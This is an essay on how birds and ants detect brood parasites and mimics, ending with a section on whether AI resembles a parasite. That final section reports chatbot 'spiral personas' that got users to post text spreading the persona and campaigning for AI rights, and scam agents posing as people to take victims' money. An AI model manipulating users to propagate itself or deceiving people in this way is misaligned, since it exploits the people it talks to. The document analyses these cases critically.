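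Only the warbler pairs that had seen a cuckoo both at their own nest and next door rejected significantly more eggs than those that had seen only parrots. In a second experiment with 32 pairs, seeing a cuckoo twice at their own nest was less effective than seeing one in each place. This makes sense because a grey barred bird at the nest might be a hawk, and a cuckoo next door might never come, so the two sightings together are better evidence of danger. The numbers are small, though, with 14 rejections in the first experiment and eight in the second. In three of the 14 rejections in the first experiment, the warblers threw out an unmarked egg of their own, so extra suspicion did lead to mistakes.

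Real cuckoos may affect hosts less than stuffed ones, since a real cuckoo leaves the nest within ten seconds and may be a much weaker cue than a stuffed one that sits there for minutes. Øien, Moksnes and colleagues (1999), in *Conditional host responses to Cuckoo Cuculus canorus parasitism*, reported on 14 reed warbler nests filmed during cuckoo visits. The warblers rejected the egg at five of the ten nests where they gave alarm calls and at none of the four where they did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Egg mimicry not the sight of a common cuckoo is the cue* covers a larger sample of 70 filmed great reed warbler nests. Birds that saw the cuckoo, even repeatedly, were no more likely to reject its egg. Rejection depended on how well the egg's background colour matched.

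Birds can also become more likely to reject a foreign egg after rejecting an earlier one. *Cuckoo Hosts Fine‐Tune Their Egg Rejection After Experiencing a Parasitism Event* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on grey bushchats in China, which lay blue eggs. When the researchers added a blue model egg to the nests of 18 pairs, only one pair rejected it. They gave another 11 pairs a white egg first and added the blue one after the birds had thrown out the white one. Six of those 11 pairs rejected the blue egg too.

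The second group included only birds that had already rejected an egg, but this probably explains little of the result, because 93% of bushchats reject white eggs anyway. A more serious problem is that the second group received the blue egg later in incubation, so they had more time to learn what their own eggs looked like. Still, great reed warblers also became stricter after finding an obvious fake, as the previous section described.

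### Young birds must learn their own eggs

A bird must acquire an internal standard before it can compare an egg with it. Lotem and colleagues compared females that bred early in the season with mid-season breeders, which were younger on average. The early breeders rejected real cuckoo eggs in 27 of 32 nests, and the mid-season breeders did so in 12 of 37.

To find out whether the younger birds lacked experience, the team replaced each egg with a dark brown one soon after the female laid it, so she hardly saw her own. Only 10 of 17 mid-season females rejected the brown eggs, compared with 12 of 13 in a group that laid normally and then received a single brown egg. Nearly all early breeders in both groups rejected the brown eggs. Most did so even when the nest contained only brown eggs, so they must have remembered their own eggs from before rather than just removing the odd one out.

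In a second experiment, the team removed some females' first clutches so that they had to nest again. Among mid-season breeders, 22 of 32 rejected a light brown egg in their first nest, compared with 20 of 22 in a second nest after they had spent some days with their own eggs. One prediction was that young females that had incubated only brown eggs would learn to treat those as their own and reject the eggs they had laid, but none did. They may have seen enough of their own eggs before the swap to recognize them, or have an inborn preference for eggs of roughly the right kind.

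Learning slowly helps a bird whose own eggs vary. Young females laid clutches that mixed light and dark eggs more often than older females did, and a young female that relied on the look of her first egg might throw out her own third egg. But while she is still learning, she may keep a cuckoo's egg and perhaps learn it as one of her own.

*Naïve hosts of avian brood parasites accept foreign eggs* confirms the effect of age in Hungary, where great reed warblers breeding for the first time rarely rejected foreign eggs and older ones did so more often. Cuckoos parasitised about 64% of nests in that area, well above the 19–41% range. The young birds therefore probably accepted the eggs because they could not yet tell which was foreign, rather than as a sensible response to low risk. Older birds may also have become warier from seeing more cuckoos.

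### Recognition without rejection

Most experiments record only whether the bird keeps or rejects the egg, so they can't distinguish a bird that doesn't notice a foreign egg from one that notices but doesn't act. Lindholm saw reed warblers pound a model egg with their beaks up to 100 times in half an hour and still keep it. At two sites with little or no parasitism, birds that pecked the model were as likely to keep it as to reject it, whereas at Wicken Fen the birds that pecked went on to reject it. Real eggs are easier to break than resin models. When Lindholm used a painted real egg, birds at the Welsh lake rejected it more often than they had rejected models, and about as often as birds at Wicken Fen did.

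Cameras have made it easier to count birds that recognise a foreign egg but don't eject it. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Egg‐Inspection Frequency Predicts Egg Recognition but Not Ejection in a Cuckoo Host*, filmed 96 female Daurian redstarts. These birds never peck their own eggs, so a peck is a fairly clear sign of recognition. Blackbirds do touch their own eggs, so Soler and colleagues counted a foreign egg as recognised only if the female touched it more often than eggs were touched in 95% of nests without a foreign egg. They also give rates from earlier work on two other species.

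| Host | Recognised but kept | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Blackbird | 17.5% of all nests, or 41% of nests where the bird recognised the egg | Soler and colleagues |
| Rufous-tailed scrub robin | 55% of cases | Soler and colleagues |
| Eastern olivaceous warbler | About half of pecked eggs | Soler and colleagues |
| Daurian redstart | 6 of the 70 females that pecked the egg | Zheng and colleagues |

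These figures are rough. Blackbirds also ejected the egg in 22% of nests without touching it often enough to meet the criterion, so the test misses many birds that recognise an egg. The redstart paper lists only 22 ejections among the 70 females that pecked and does not account for the other 48. However, only nine of the 89 females that the team could follow to the end kept the egg, so the true proportion must be low.

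The redstarts spent about 24 seconds inspecting their eggs in the hour after the foreign egg arrived, up from 13 seconds in the hour before. Birds that inspected more were more likely to peck the foreign egg, but no more likely to eject it. So few birds kept the egg that a modest effect on ejection could easily have gone undetected. Zheng and colleagues also cite earlier work in which every redstart that recognised the foreign egg ejected it when the risk of parasitism was high, but only half did so when there was no risk.

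Whether a bird ejects a foreign egg also depends on how hard the egg is to remove. In *Could a Factor That Does Not Affect Egg Recognition Influence the Decision*, Ruiz-Raya, Soler and colleagues (2015) gave blackbirds bright red eggs of the same size but different weights. The birds touched heavy and light eggs equally often, and touched both far more than their own eggs when they first returned to the nest. Yet within two hours they had ejected about a third of the lighter eggs and none of the heavy ones. Within five days they had ejected only 21% of the heavy eggs.

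The simple model has one threshold, but these birds seem to need less evidence to examine an egg than to remove it. The same may be true of people, since someone who suspects a message is fake may keep replying if ending the conversation is awkward. In that case, better detection alone would not protect them.

### Evolutionary lag or equilibrium

Many hosts keep eggs that look nothing like their own. Davies classed a species as an accepter if it rejected no more than a quarter of poorly matched eggs. By that measure, 15 of 58 cuckoo hosts are accepters, and so are 27 of 51 hosts of cowbirds, the brood parasites of the Americas. One explanation, evolutionary lag, is that these hosts would do better to reject but selection has not had enough time to produce the defence, in which case more exposure to parasites should eventually produce it. The other, equilibrium, is that acceptance is already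 the best they can do given the harm mistakes cause, in which case tolerance will last as long as rejection remains risky.

Cowbirds provide the best evidence for lag. They spread through North America over the past two centuries as people cleared the forests, so hosts in grassland and scrub have been exposed to them far longer than forest birds have. Davies reports that Hosoi and Rothstein found stronger rejection among the old hosts, even after allowing for how much each species loses to a cowbird. Species that lose more also reject more, but only among the old hosts. Equilibrium alone would not predict that the length of exposure matters.

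The case for equilibrium is strongest where the parasite's egg closely resembles the host's. The 94% rejection of dark brown eggs in Japan makes it unlikely that a gene for rejection was still spreading there. Many biologists had used such a spread to explain rejection rates of around 60%. Takasu and colleagues showed in 1993 that a stable mixture of accepters and rejecters could arise if cuckoos decline as rejection spreads, until parasitism is too rare for rejection to benefit the host.

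Lotem and colleagues calculated how error-prone a bird would have to be for acceptance to pay. Let e be the chance that a rejecter picks the wrong egg, whether or not the nest contains a cuckoo's egg. With a clutch of four, trying to reject gains three eggs in a fraction p(1 − e) of nests and loses one egg in a fraction (1 − p)e. Acceptance is better when

e > 3p/(1 + 2p).

If cuckoos parasitise 5% of nests, young females do better to accept foreign eggs if they would make mistakes more than 14% of the time when trying to reject them. At 20% parasitism, the rate in two of the study's three years, that error rate would have to exceed 43%. The team responds that warblers move around and that the parasitism rate over the whole region is probably only 1–6%. The error rate is crucial to the argument, but the team found no way to measure it. Øien and colleagues report that acceptance was always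 much more harmful than rejection in their Czech reed warblers, which is evidence against equilibrium in that population.

At the same 5% parasitism, Lindholm's formula from the previous section gives a much lower break-even point, under 3%, because her rejecters catch few well-matched cuckoo eggs and so gain less from rejecting. The equilibrium argument is therefore more convincing for good copies than for eggs that a host is unlikely to mistake for its own.

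Magpies in Spain increased their rejection of foreign eggs by 28% in nine years as parasitism by great spotted cuckoos rose from 40% to 60% of nests. This rapid change does not settle the dispute, because it could reflect the population evolving stronger defences or individual birds responding to more cuckoos. Defences can also outlast the threat. Blackbirds eject foreign eggs although cuckoos do not currently use them as hosts, and *Geographical Variation in Egg Rejection by Azure‐Winged Magpies (Cyanopica cyanus) Across China* notes that egg recognition can persist for generations after parasitism stops.

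The two views also differ on why hosts feed cuckoo chicks. Dawkins and Krebs suggested that egg rejection evolves first because it saves the brood, whereas rejecting the chick after it has emptied the nest is too late to save it. Lotem proposed in 1993 that learning to recognise chicks would be harmful. A pair parasitised in its first season would see only a cuckoo chick, learn to accept chicks that look like it, and reject its own young ever after. Hosts do better if they feed any chick in the nest. His argument explains why even hosts that recognise eggs very well never reject the chick.

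Davies concludes that nature contains both hosts whose defences lag behind the cuckoo's evolution and hosts at equilibrium. He proposes a genetic test of whether lag is important. If it is, the cuckoo lineages that began using their hosts most recently should have the least discriminating hosts and lay the eggs that least resemble their hosts' eggs.

### What egg experiments cannot show

A rejection rate alone does not separate the threshold from discriminability. The bushchats that rejected more blue eggs after a white one may have become more suspicious, better at telling eggs apart, or both. An experimenter would need to know how often the same birds throw out their own eggs when there is no foreign egg to distinguish these possibilities. That rate is hard to measure because such mistakes are rare and eggs also disappear for other reasons.

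Researchers usually test each nest only once. If birds at half the nests reject the egg, half the birds may always reject such eggs, or every bird may do so half the time. The two possibilities lead to different predictions about what happens when parasitism increases.

The choice of model egg can distort the results. Davies points out that different teams used different models and called eggs "non-mimetic" without measuring how closely they matched the host's. Li and colleagues did not measure colour either, so they cannot say whether the white or the blue egg looked closer to the bushchats' own. Warblers cannot puncture a clay egg, so a warbler that has recognised one as foreign may also appear not to have done so.

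Finally, the calculations of hosts' losses mostly count eggs. They leave out the effort of building a second nest and the poorer prospects of chicks that fledge late in the season, so they overestimate the benefit of desertion.

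## Field studies of identity marks, shared calls and retaliation

A host that only looks for odd eggs has little protection once the parasite lays good copies. In some African birds, each female lays eggs with her own colours and markings, which biologists call a signature. This makes copying harder, because a parasite's egg that matches one clutch will look wrong in many others. *Hosts elevate either within-clutch consistency or between-clutch distinctiveness of egg phenotypes* traces the idea to Charles Swynnerton, who studied egg rejection in south-eastern Africa more than a century ago. A good signature should differ clearly between females and vary little among one female's eggs.

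### Eggs that identify their owner

In southern Zambia, the cuckoo finch parasitises four species of small warbler. In *Categorical identity signatures can reduce host error rates during brood parasitism*, Dixit, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well birds of each species recognise their own eggs. They replaced one egg in each nest with an egg from another female of the same species and watched the nest for up to four days.

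Zitting cisticolas, one of the four hosts, lay six types of egg. The background is blue or white, and the markings are pale speckles, dark speckles or larger pale blotches. The birds rejected 51 of the 52 foreign eggs that were of a different type from their own, and kept 35 of the 38 that were of the same type. In total they kept 36 of 90 foreign eggs, and they threw out an egg of their own in only one of the 90 trials. The other three species kept about half of the foreign eggs and rejected their own more often.

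The figure of 36 in 90 probably makes zitting cisticolas look worse at rejecting foreign eggs than they are. The team had to use whatever eggs were available, and 42% of them matched the host's type. About 17% would have matched if the six types were equally common and the eggs were chosen at random. Dixit and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model to the birds' responses and applied it to random pairs of eggs. It predicted that zitting cisticolas would keep 15.4% of other females' eggs and 15.2% of real cuckoo finch eggs. It predicted that tawny-flanked prinias, whose eggs vary continuously, would keep 34.7% of real cuckoo finch eggs.

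The same model predicted that zitting cisticolas would reject 11% of their own eggs, far more than the experiment found. The birds may use features that nobody measured. Or a foreign egg may draw their attention away from a slightly odd egg of their own, in which case mistakes could be more common in nests without a foreign egg.

Both error rates can be low because the trade-off in the threshold model applies only when discriminability stays the same, and distinct types make eggs easier to tell apart. A host that accepts its own type and rejects all others never throws out its own eggs, and with n equally common types it accepts a parasite's egg only 1/n of the time. With six types that is about 17%, close to the model's prediction. Simulations by Dixit and colleagues showed that distinct types also help a host that uses an ordinary threshold. Few eggs fall in the gap between two types, so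 the host can tolerate more variation in its own eggs without accepting many more foreign ones.

With only four species, some other difference between them could explain the result. It is also unclear why more hosts do not lay distinct types of egg. One reason may be that where parasites copy the common types, a female whose eggs are intermediate between those types does better than her neighbours, and intermediate eggs gradually become more common among her descendants.

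### How variation between individuals raises d′

If a parasite's eggs had exactly the same range of colours as the host's, a person sorting a mixed pile into the two species could do no better than chance, so d′ would be 0. But a host has an easier task, because she only needs to know whether an egg is hers.

Let u be the standard deviation of some egg feature between females, and w the standard deviation within one female's clutch. The host compares each egg with the average of her own. Her own eggs differ from that average with a standard deviation of w. If the parasite's eggs vary in the same way as the host's and she lays in a random nest, her egg differs from the host's average with a standard deviation of

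√(2u² + w²).

If all females lay the same range of eggs, u is 0 and the two spreads are equal. As u grows, foreign eggs differ more from the host's average egg, while her own eggs differ from it no more than before. The host uses the size of this difference as her cue, so the cue's d′ rises. Laying more consistent eggs, which reduces w, also raises d′.

Suppose egg features are normally distributed and a host rejects any egg more than two standard deviations from the average of her own eggs. She rejects about 5% of her own eggs however much other females' eggs vary. If all females have the same average, she keeps 95% of foreign eggs. If the standard deviation of females' averages equals that of a single female's eggs, she keeps 75%, and if it is three times as large, she keeps 35%. Some foreign eggs will match by chance, but fewer will match on several features at once. With three independent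 features that each vary as much as in the last case, she could keep under 8% of foreign eggs while still rejecting only about 5% of her own.

The fork-tailed drongo shows how well this can work against an excellent mimic. In *When perfection isn't enough*, Lund, Dixit and colleagues (2023) found that the eggs of its parasite, the African cuckoo, are near-perfect copies on average and cover the full range of drongo eggs. In 114 experiments, they gave drongos another drongo's egg, choosing a similar one where possible, and the drongos still rejected about two-thirds. In six of these trials, the drongos threw out an egg of their own. The researchers used these results to simulate cuckoos laying in random nests, and predicted that drongos would reject 93.7% of the cuckoo eggs. Cuckoos remain common in the study area, where the team found their eggs in 17.3% of 196 drongo nests.

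Signatures also keep changing, which makes them harder for the parasite to copy. *Chase-away evolution maintains imperfect mimicry in a brood parasite–host system* compares 414 prinia eggs with 162 cuckoo finch eggs from 1970 to 2020. The parasite's eggs evolved rapidly but remained imperfect copies because the prinias' eggs were changing too.

A signature is useful only if the host recognises it. Yan, Wang and Liang (2025), in *How Do Oriental Reed Warblers Recognize Cuckoo Eggs?*, found that Oriental reed warblers rejected nearly all plain budgerigar eggs but kept another female's egg in all 30 nests tested. They suggest that the birds may know what their species' eggs look like without recognising their own. If so, a parasite that could copy the species' general egg pattern would deceive every pair.

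Trust cues such as fluency and warmth resemble that general type, while details specific to one relationship are closer to a signature. But a cuckoo finch appears to lay without regard to whether her egg matches the clutch, and she cannot change its appearance for each nest. A human impostor can research a victim first, and a language model can then adapt each message to what the impostor finds. Personal details therefore protect people only if impostors cannot find them, which is why identity credentials rely on secrets the holder never has to reveal.

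### A call that chicks learn in the egg

The superb fairy-wren, a small Australian bird, may teach its young a call that identifies them. In 2012 Diane Colombelli-Négrel and colleagues reported that mothers call to their eggs, and that the chicks' begging calls later contain elements of the mother's call. When the researchers moved eggs between nests, the chicks' calls resembled the foster mother's more closely than the genetic mother's, so the chicks had probably learned part of the call before hatching. The begging calls of Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo, the wren's main parasite, resembled the mother's call least. Parents also responded less to recordings of chicks from other nests, whether wrens or cuckoos, than to those of their own chicks.

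The team called this a password, but it is less clear that parents use it to decide which chicks to abandon. A weak response to a recording does not show that a parent would desert a live chick. The call may also be one of several cues, because Langmore, Feeney and colleagues (2012), in *Learned recognition of brood parasitic cuckoos in the superb fairy-wren Malurus cyaneus*, describe influences that a password alone would not explain. Whether fairy-wrens reject a chick depends partly on whether adult cuckoos are in the area. Females that have already raised a brood make fewer mistakes than first-time mothers, although a first-time mother presumably knows her own call just as well.

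A cuckoo embryo in the same nest can also hear the call, but it hatches before the host's chicks and so has less time to learn the call. A family passphrase is similarly vulnerable if an impostor can overhear it.

### Guarding the nest

Hosts that keep a parasite from laying don't have to recognise its eggs or chicks. Fairy-wrens never reject eggs, so keeping adult cuckoos away is especially important for them. Langmore and colleagues tested whether fairy-wrens have to learn what a cuckoo looks like. They placed a freeze-dried shining bronze-cuckoo, and a harmless honeyeater for comparison, near nests at four sites around Canberra. Cuckoos parasitised many nests at two of the sites and almost none at the other two.

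Birds at the heavily parasitised sites mobbed the model cuckoo intensively and gave a whining call that seemed to summon others. At the other two sites, most birds reacted to the cuckoo little more than to the honeyeater. Genetic differences probably don't explain this, because all four sites lay within 3.5 km of one another and young females move almost a kilometre on average to breed. At sites where cuckoos were absent, birds that had met them before still mobbed the model, and did so more than inexperienced birds.

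Learning lets a population respond quickly to a new parasite, but it leaves young birds vulnerable until they have seen one. They may sometimes be able to learn from other birds without being parasitised themselves. Langmore and colleagues cite an experiment in which reed warblers mobbed cuckoos more after watching their neighbours mob them.

Adult parasites can be mimics too. The female cuckoo finch looks like the female of a harmless species, the bishop. In the experiments in *Evidence for aggressive mimicry in an adult brood parasitic bird*, its prinia hosts did not distinguish between models of the two. A foreign egg was rejected by 58% of pairs that had seen a female cuckoo finch near the nest, 63% that had seen a female bishop, and only 39% that had seen a male bishop, which looks different. The groups contained just 16 to 18 pairs each, but the result suggests that the disguise now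 helps the cuckoo finch little, because prinias treat every bird that looks like her as a threat and become more suspicious of their eggs even after seeing a harmless bishop.

Some barriers keep parasites out without the host having to recognize them. Jeffrey Hoover, who studies prothonotary warblers, a yellow songbird, in Illinois, found that cowbirds could not enter nest boxes with a 32 mm entrance hole, while the much smaller warblers could. The same boxes made it possible to test a more aggressive tactic used by cowbirds.

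### Punishing hosts that reject

In 1979 Amotz Zahavi suggested that some hosts keep foreign eggs because the parasite would otherwise destroy their nest, an idea now called the mafia hypothesis. It requires the parasite to return to the nest and check whether its egg is still there. Under this hypothesis, a host may recognise the egg as foreign and still do better to keep it.

Punishment lowers the payoff for rejecting a mimic, and with it B in the threshold model. Suppose that a host raises a young of its own if it accepts the parasite's egg and r if it rejects it without punishment. If punishment follows with probability q and leaves the host with s young from a later nest, acceptance is better when

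a > (1 − q)r + qs.

Suppose a host raises an average of three of its own young if it accepts a parasite's egg, four if it rejects the egg and goes unpunished, and none if it rejects the egg and is punished. Accepting is then better once parasites punish more than a quarter of rejections. If a host that accepts raises only 0.4 of its own young on average, parasites would have to punish more than 90% of rejections. A reed warbler that accepts a cuckoo's egg raises none of its own young, so the threat of punishment gives it no reason to accept. The hypothesis that retaliation makes hosts accept eggs can apply only where some of the host's young survive beside the parasite.

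Magpies in southern Spain meet this condition, because the great spotted cuckoo chick does not push its nestmates out of the nest. *Bullies of the Bird World* (Kuznik, 1997) describes the first experimental test, which Manuel Soler and colleagues published in 1995. Between 1990 and 1992 they removed cuckoo eggs from 29 magpie nests and left them in 28 others. Predators then completely destroyed 16 of the nests without cuckoo eggs and three of the nests with them. Of the other 13 nests without cuckoo eggs, cuckoos had apparently damaged three, crows had raided one, and nine remained intact.

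The difference is large, but other biologists doubted the explanation. Stephen Rothstein said the results pointed in the right direction but were not overwhelming, and Robert Payne noted that many people had watched cuckoo nests for years without seeing such behaviour. Similar studies of great spotted cuckoos in Israel and common cuckoos in Japan found no sign of it. A later Spanish experiment, described in *Great spotted cuckoo nestlings have no antipredatory effect*, also found none when researchers replaced newly hatched cuckoos with magpie chicks. This experiment is weaker evidence against the hypothesis, since a returning cuckoo would still have found chicks in the nest.

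### The cowbird experiment

In *Retaliatory mafia behavior by a parasitic cowbird favors host acceptance*, Hoover and Robinson (2007) put warbler nest boxes on greased poles to keep out predators other than cowbirds. These poles had protected over 95% of nests in earlier years. They removed cowbird eggs from some nests, left them in others, and controlled whether cowbirds could return by varying the size of the entrance hole.

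| Cowbird egg | Cowbirds could enter during incubation | Nests | Nests destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | Yes | 46 | 56% |
| Never present | Yes | 72 | 20% |
| Left in the nest | Yes | 32 | 6% |
| Removed | No | 16 | 0% |
| Never present | No | 16 | 0% |

Nobody saw who destroyed the nests, but the evidence points strongly to cowbirds. No nests failed after the team removed the cowbird egg and narrowed the hole to keep cowbirds out. Some should have failed if the warblers were deserting because they had lost eggs or because researchers had disturbed them. Another 17 nests, which warblers began after cowbirds had stopped laying for the year, also survived even though cowbirds could get in.

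The motive is harder to establish, because a cowbird may destroy a nest simply to make the host build another one that the cowbird can lay in. This behaviour, which biologists call farming, explains why cowbirds destroyed a fifth of the nests that had never contained cowbird eggs. Cowbirds parasitised 85% of the 20 nests that warblers built after losing one, compared with 36% of other nests from the same period.

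Hoover and Robinson argue that farming alone would have produced equal losses in the first two groups, so the higher rate after egg removal shows retaliation as well. However, a cowbird that has already laid in a nest knows where it is and may revisit it more often. She might then destroy the nest when she finds no cowbird egg inside, without any tendency to punish the host. Either motive would put the same pressure on the host. Nests from which the team had removed cowbird eggs produced 60% fewer warbler young than nests where the eggs remained. This figure covers one nesting attempt per pair, not the birds' losses over a whole season.

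*Twenty-two years of brood parasitism data do not support the mafia hypothesis* (Turner, Hauber and Reichard, 2022) reports contrary evidence from another cowbird host, a sparrow called the dark-eyed junco, in Virginia. Researchers had removed cowbird eggs from 116 junco nests and left them in 46. Young juncos were more likely to survive in the nests where the eggs had been removed. Only five of the other 46 nests produced any juncos that survived to leave the nest, so juncos there had little to gain from accepting cowbirds, even if cowbirds retaliated when hosts rejected them.

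This was not a planned experiment, and cowbirds had reached the area only in the 1960s. Turner and colleagues suggest that retaliation may be local, or the habit of a few females. They also mention a video of a cowbird pecking junco chicks in a nest where no cowbird had laid, which looks more like farming. *Video evidence that cuckoos farm their hosts by ejecting nestlings* describes a clearer example. A cuckoo threw the chicks out of a Daurian redstart's nest, then laid in the new nest the redstart built.

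Retaliation also poses an evolutionary puzzle, because destroying the nest cannot bring back the lost egg. *Plastic behaviors in hosts promote the emergence of retaliatory parasites* models how retaliation could benefit the parasite's later young, if hosts become more accepting after punishment. But hosts gain from becoming more accepting only if many parasites already retaliate, so it is hard to see how either behaviour could begin. Farming may help explain the origin, because it already gives parasites a reason to destroy nests that lack their eggs. *Coevolutionary interactions between farmers and mafia induce host acceptance* models farming and retaliation together and finds that they can lead hosts to accept parasitism.

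Extortion works on people in a similar way. Someone who pays a blackmailer usually knows what kind of person they are dealing with, so better detection would not help them, and they need protection from the threat instead.

### One chick that sounds like a brood

Once a common cuckoo chick has emptied the nest, it needs about as much food as a whole brood of reed warblers but has only one mouth to show. In 1999 Rebecca Kilner, David Noble and Nicholas Davies showed that reed warblers decide how much food to bring based on the total area of open mouths and the rate of begging calls. The cuckoo's mouth is large but smaller than a brood's mouths combined, so the chick makes up the difference by calling so fast that it sounds like many chicks.

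The same group had tested the effect of the calls a year earlier. They temporarily put a single blackbird or song thrush chick, about the size of a young cuckoo, in a reed warbler's nest. Despite its size, the chick got less food than a cuckoo would. When a loudspeaker beside the nest played the calls of a cuckoo chick or a brood of reed warblers, the warblers brought it as much food as they would bring a cuckoo. Bringing more food in response to more calling normally works well, since more calling usually means more hungry young, but the warblers do it without checking whose chick is calling.

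Magpies reject foreign eggs but feed great spotted cuckoo chicks. Soler, Soler and colleagues (1995) tested whether magpies fail to recognize the chick because it gives them an unusually strong stimulus, and concluded that this is not the reason. Exaggerated begging may better explain how much food a cuckoo chick gets than why its host fails to reject it.

### The shared scent of an ant colony

Ants recognise nestmates by a mixture of waxy hydrocarbons on their bodies. Workers spread these chemicals by grooming and feeding one another, which gives the colony a common scent. Thousands of ants can recognise one another this way without learning each individual's features. But an intruder with the right scent can fool the whole colony, whereas a cuckoo finch must match each host female's eggs separately.

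Slave-making ants exploit the way ants recognise nestmates by scent. They raid the nests of other species for young, which grow up to work for them, and the two species then live together. In an experiment cited in *Informational parasites in code evolution* (Burgos and Polani, 2015), Patrizia D'Ettorre and colleagues put cocoons of a European slave-maker into laboratory colonies of four other species. The ants that emerged developed a scent matching that of whichever species had reared them, so they did not need a perfect copy from birth.

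Burgos and Polani used a computer model to study the general weakness of shared codes. A population of 256 simulated agents evolved codes for sharing information about their environment, and the researchers then added a parasite designed to cause as much confusion as possible. It adopted the most common messages and gave them different meanings, which made it hard to identify. A measure of mutual understanding fell from 3.93 to 2.55 bits, out of a maximum of 4, then recovered to 3.50 once the agents had changed their codes. Having several messages with the same meaning also limited the damage, because the parasite could not corrupt them all. This parasite was designed only to disrupt communication, whereas a slave-making ant needs the colony to keep working.

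## Arguments over whether AI agents resemble parasites

Several writers have compared AI to a parasite, but they disagree about whether the parasite is the software, the company that sells it, or a pattern of text that people and models copy. A defence against the wrong one may not reduce the parasite's gains.

### Useful partners that become harmful

Rob Brooks, an evolutionary biologist in Sydney, compared AI with parasites in *The Quarterly Review of Biology* in 2024, and summarises the comparison in Live Science's *AI could shrink our brains, evolutionary biologist predicts*. He begins with mutualism, a relationship in which two species each provide something the other needs. Computers already do a lot of remembering and calculating for people. But mutualists can evolve into parasites, and Brooks suggests that social media changed in a similar way. It began as a useful way to stay in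 touch, then captured so much attention that many users no longer have enough time for sleep or other people. AI could change in the same way if it becomes better at holding attention.

Much of Brooks's paper is about human genes. He speculates, for example, that people who rely on AI to remember things may evolve smaller brains. According to SciTechDaily's *Are Smaller Brains the Future?* (2024), he expects such genetic effects to be small compared with the effects on people's lives and culture.

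Brooks and the philosopher Rachael Brown later applied the idea to smartphones. In Open Forum's *The six-legged smart phone*, they call the phone a parasite. But the phone itself gains nothing from being used, and by their own account the benefits go to app companies and advertisers.

### A simulated parasite

Hu-Bolz and Stovold (2025), in *Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?*, looked for parasitism in the flow of information between a person and a chatbot. In their scenario, the person can learn from the world, which takes effort, or ask the chatbot, which is easier but less reliable. The more the person asks, the worse they become at finding things out for themselves, so they ask even more. Meanwhile, the chatbot learns about the person and, through them, about the world.

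The simulation represents this with three variables, each either 0 or 1: whether the user knows the task well, whether the chatbot's underlying model is strong, and whether the environment is complex. The researchers chose weights that determine how the current values affect each variable's chance of being 1 at the next step. They then calculated three measures.

- Entropy measures how unpredictable a variable is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a variable that never changes has an entropy of zero.
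- Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.
- Transfer entropy from the user to the chatbot measures how much the user's current state helps to predict the chatbot's next state, for an observer who already knows the chatbot's current state. Unlike mutual information, it can differ between the two directions.

For example, suppose the user's state changes at random, like repeated coin tosses, and the chatbot always copies the user's previous state. Transfer entropy is then one bit from user to chatbot and zero in the other direction. The mutual information between their states at any one moment is zero, because the copy is a step late.

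In the run that Hu-Bolz and Stovold call a "machine parasite", the chatbot's entropy fell while the user's stayed high. Mutual information peaked early and then dropped. The user strongly influenced the chatbot but learned almost nothing from it, and Hu-Bolz and Stovold interpret this one-way flow as parasitic.

This is weak evidence about real chatbots. The researchers set the weights so that the chatbot barely affected the user, which largely guaranteed a one-way flow. A one-way flow also does not imply harm. A court stenographer takes in information from the speakers without giving any back, but the speakers lose nothing, because copying information does not use it up. In the original scenario, the harm comes from dependence, which requires the chatbot to influence the user strongly, and in this run it barely does. Hu-Bolz and Stovold acknowledge that they have not calibrated the model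 with real data, and they plan user studies. To identify a parasite, those studies would need to measure whether users end up worse off.

One question is whether a person and a chatbot can merge into a single individual. *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, describes a similar proposal by the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg. If such a merger were complete, there would no longer be a separate host for the chatbot to exploit.

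### A parasite made of text

The LessWrong essay *Persona Parasitology* (2026) is about "spiral personas", characters that some chatbots adopted, often with imagery of spirals and alchemy. These personas encouraged users to post text that could bring out similar characters in other people's chatbots. Adele Lopez had already documented the personas and described them as parasitic.

According to the essay, the parasite is the pattern of text that people and models pass on, and the character is more like a symptom. A character could therefore be sincerely kind even if the pattern behind it harms users as it spreads.

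The essay applies a principle from parasitology, that a parasite's harmfulness depends on how it spreads. A persona that lasts through a long private relationship needs a user who keeps coming back, so the principle predicts limited harm. If the persona spreads through users' posts, users need to function only long enough to post. If it spreads by getting text into the training data of later models, it no longer needs the user once the text is online. If models pass it directly to one another, selection does not limit the harm to people.

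The essay makes four predictions. Within about a year, distinct strains should appear, each suited to one way of spreading. Features that help a pattern spread, such as campaigning for AI rights, should persist while spirals and other decoration change. If developers suppress the personas, subtler ones should appear within months. Cases should also divide into very mild and very harmful ones, though this prediction is particularly uncertain. The essay proposes checking the first prediction in late 2026. If the personas still look alike then, or if individual personas spread in several ways, parasitology is not a very useful guide to them.

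Some readers objected that ordinary training could explain the personas without any competition between patterns. A model trained to win users' approval may learn that vaguely spiritual talk pleases some of them. Readers also had the impression that cases became rarer after OpenAI retired GPT-4o, the model in which the personas were most common. If so, the personas depended heavily on one product and spread poorly to others. But nobody offered systematic counts, and a decline would not show whether the remaining personas had become more varied.

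### Who gains in three cases

One can identify a parasite by comparing how each party fares in the relationship with how it would fare without it. If both are better off with the relationship, it is a mutualism and neither is a parasite.

The language model itself is a poor candidate for the parasite. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, points out that deception in biology serves an interest. When a moth's deceptive wing pattern works, the genes that produce it become more common. Nothing like this happens to a deployed model that deceives someone, although the company might choose to build its next model along similar lines.

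| | Scam agent | Companion app | Honest assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | The victim | The user, if the app leaves them worse off | None |
| Parasite | The criminal operator | The company, if its user is worse off | None |
| Mimic | The agent, which poses as a person | None, because the user knows it is a machine | None |
| Host's loss | Money | Time, sleep, other relationships or personal data | None overall |

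The clearest case is the scam agent, whose operator gains while the victim loses. The developer of the underlying model is usually a third party whose product the operator misuses. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry argues that when people build AI for attacks or to hold users' attention, any resulting harm comes from human aims such as profit. He compares this to tobacco companies designing cigarettes to be addictive.

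Whether a companion app resembles a parasite can differ from one user to the next. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) examines roleplay on Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to fictional characters. Some users reported missing real-life engagements to spend more time there, and some said they were "uninterested in anything else anymore". These reports show that some users lose something by using the service, but not how many do or whether they lose more than they gain.

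Suppose a user pays $10 a month for an AI agent's companionship and values it at $40, which leaves them $30 better off. Another user pays the same and values the companionship equally, but also loses sleep and time with friends worth $50, which leaves them $20 worse off. The provider earns $10 from each, so no one could tell from its accounts which relationship is parasitic.

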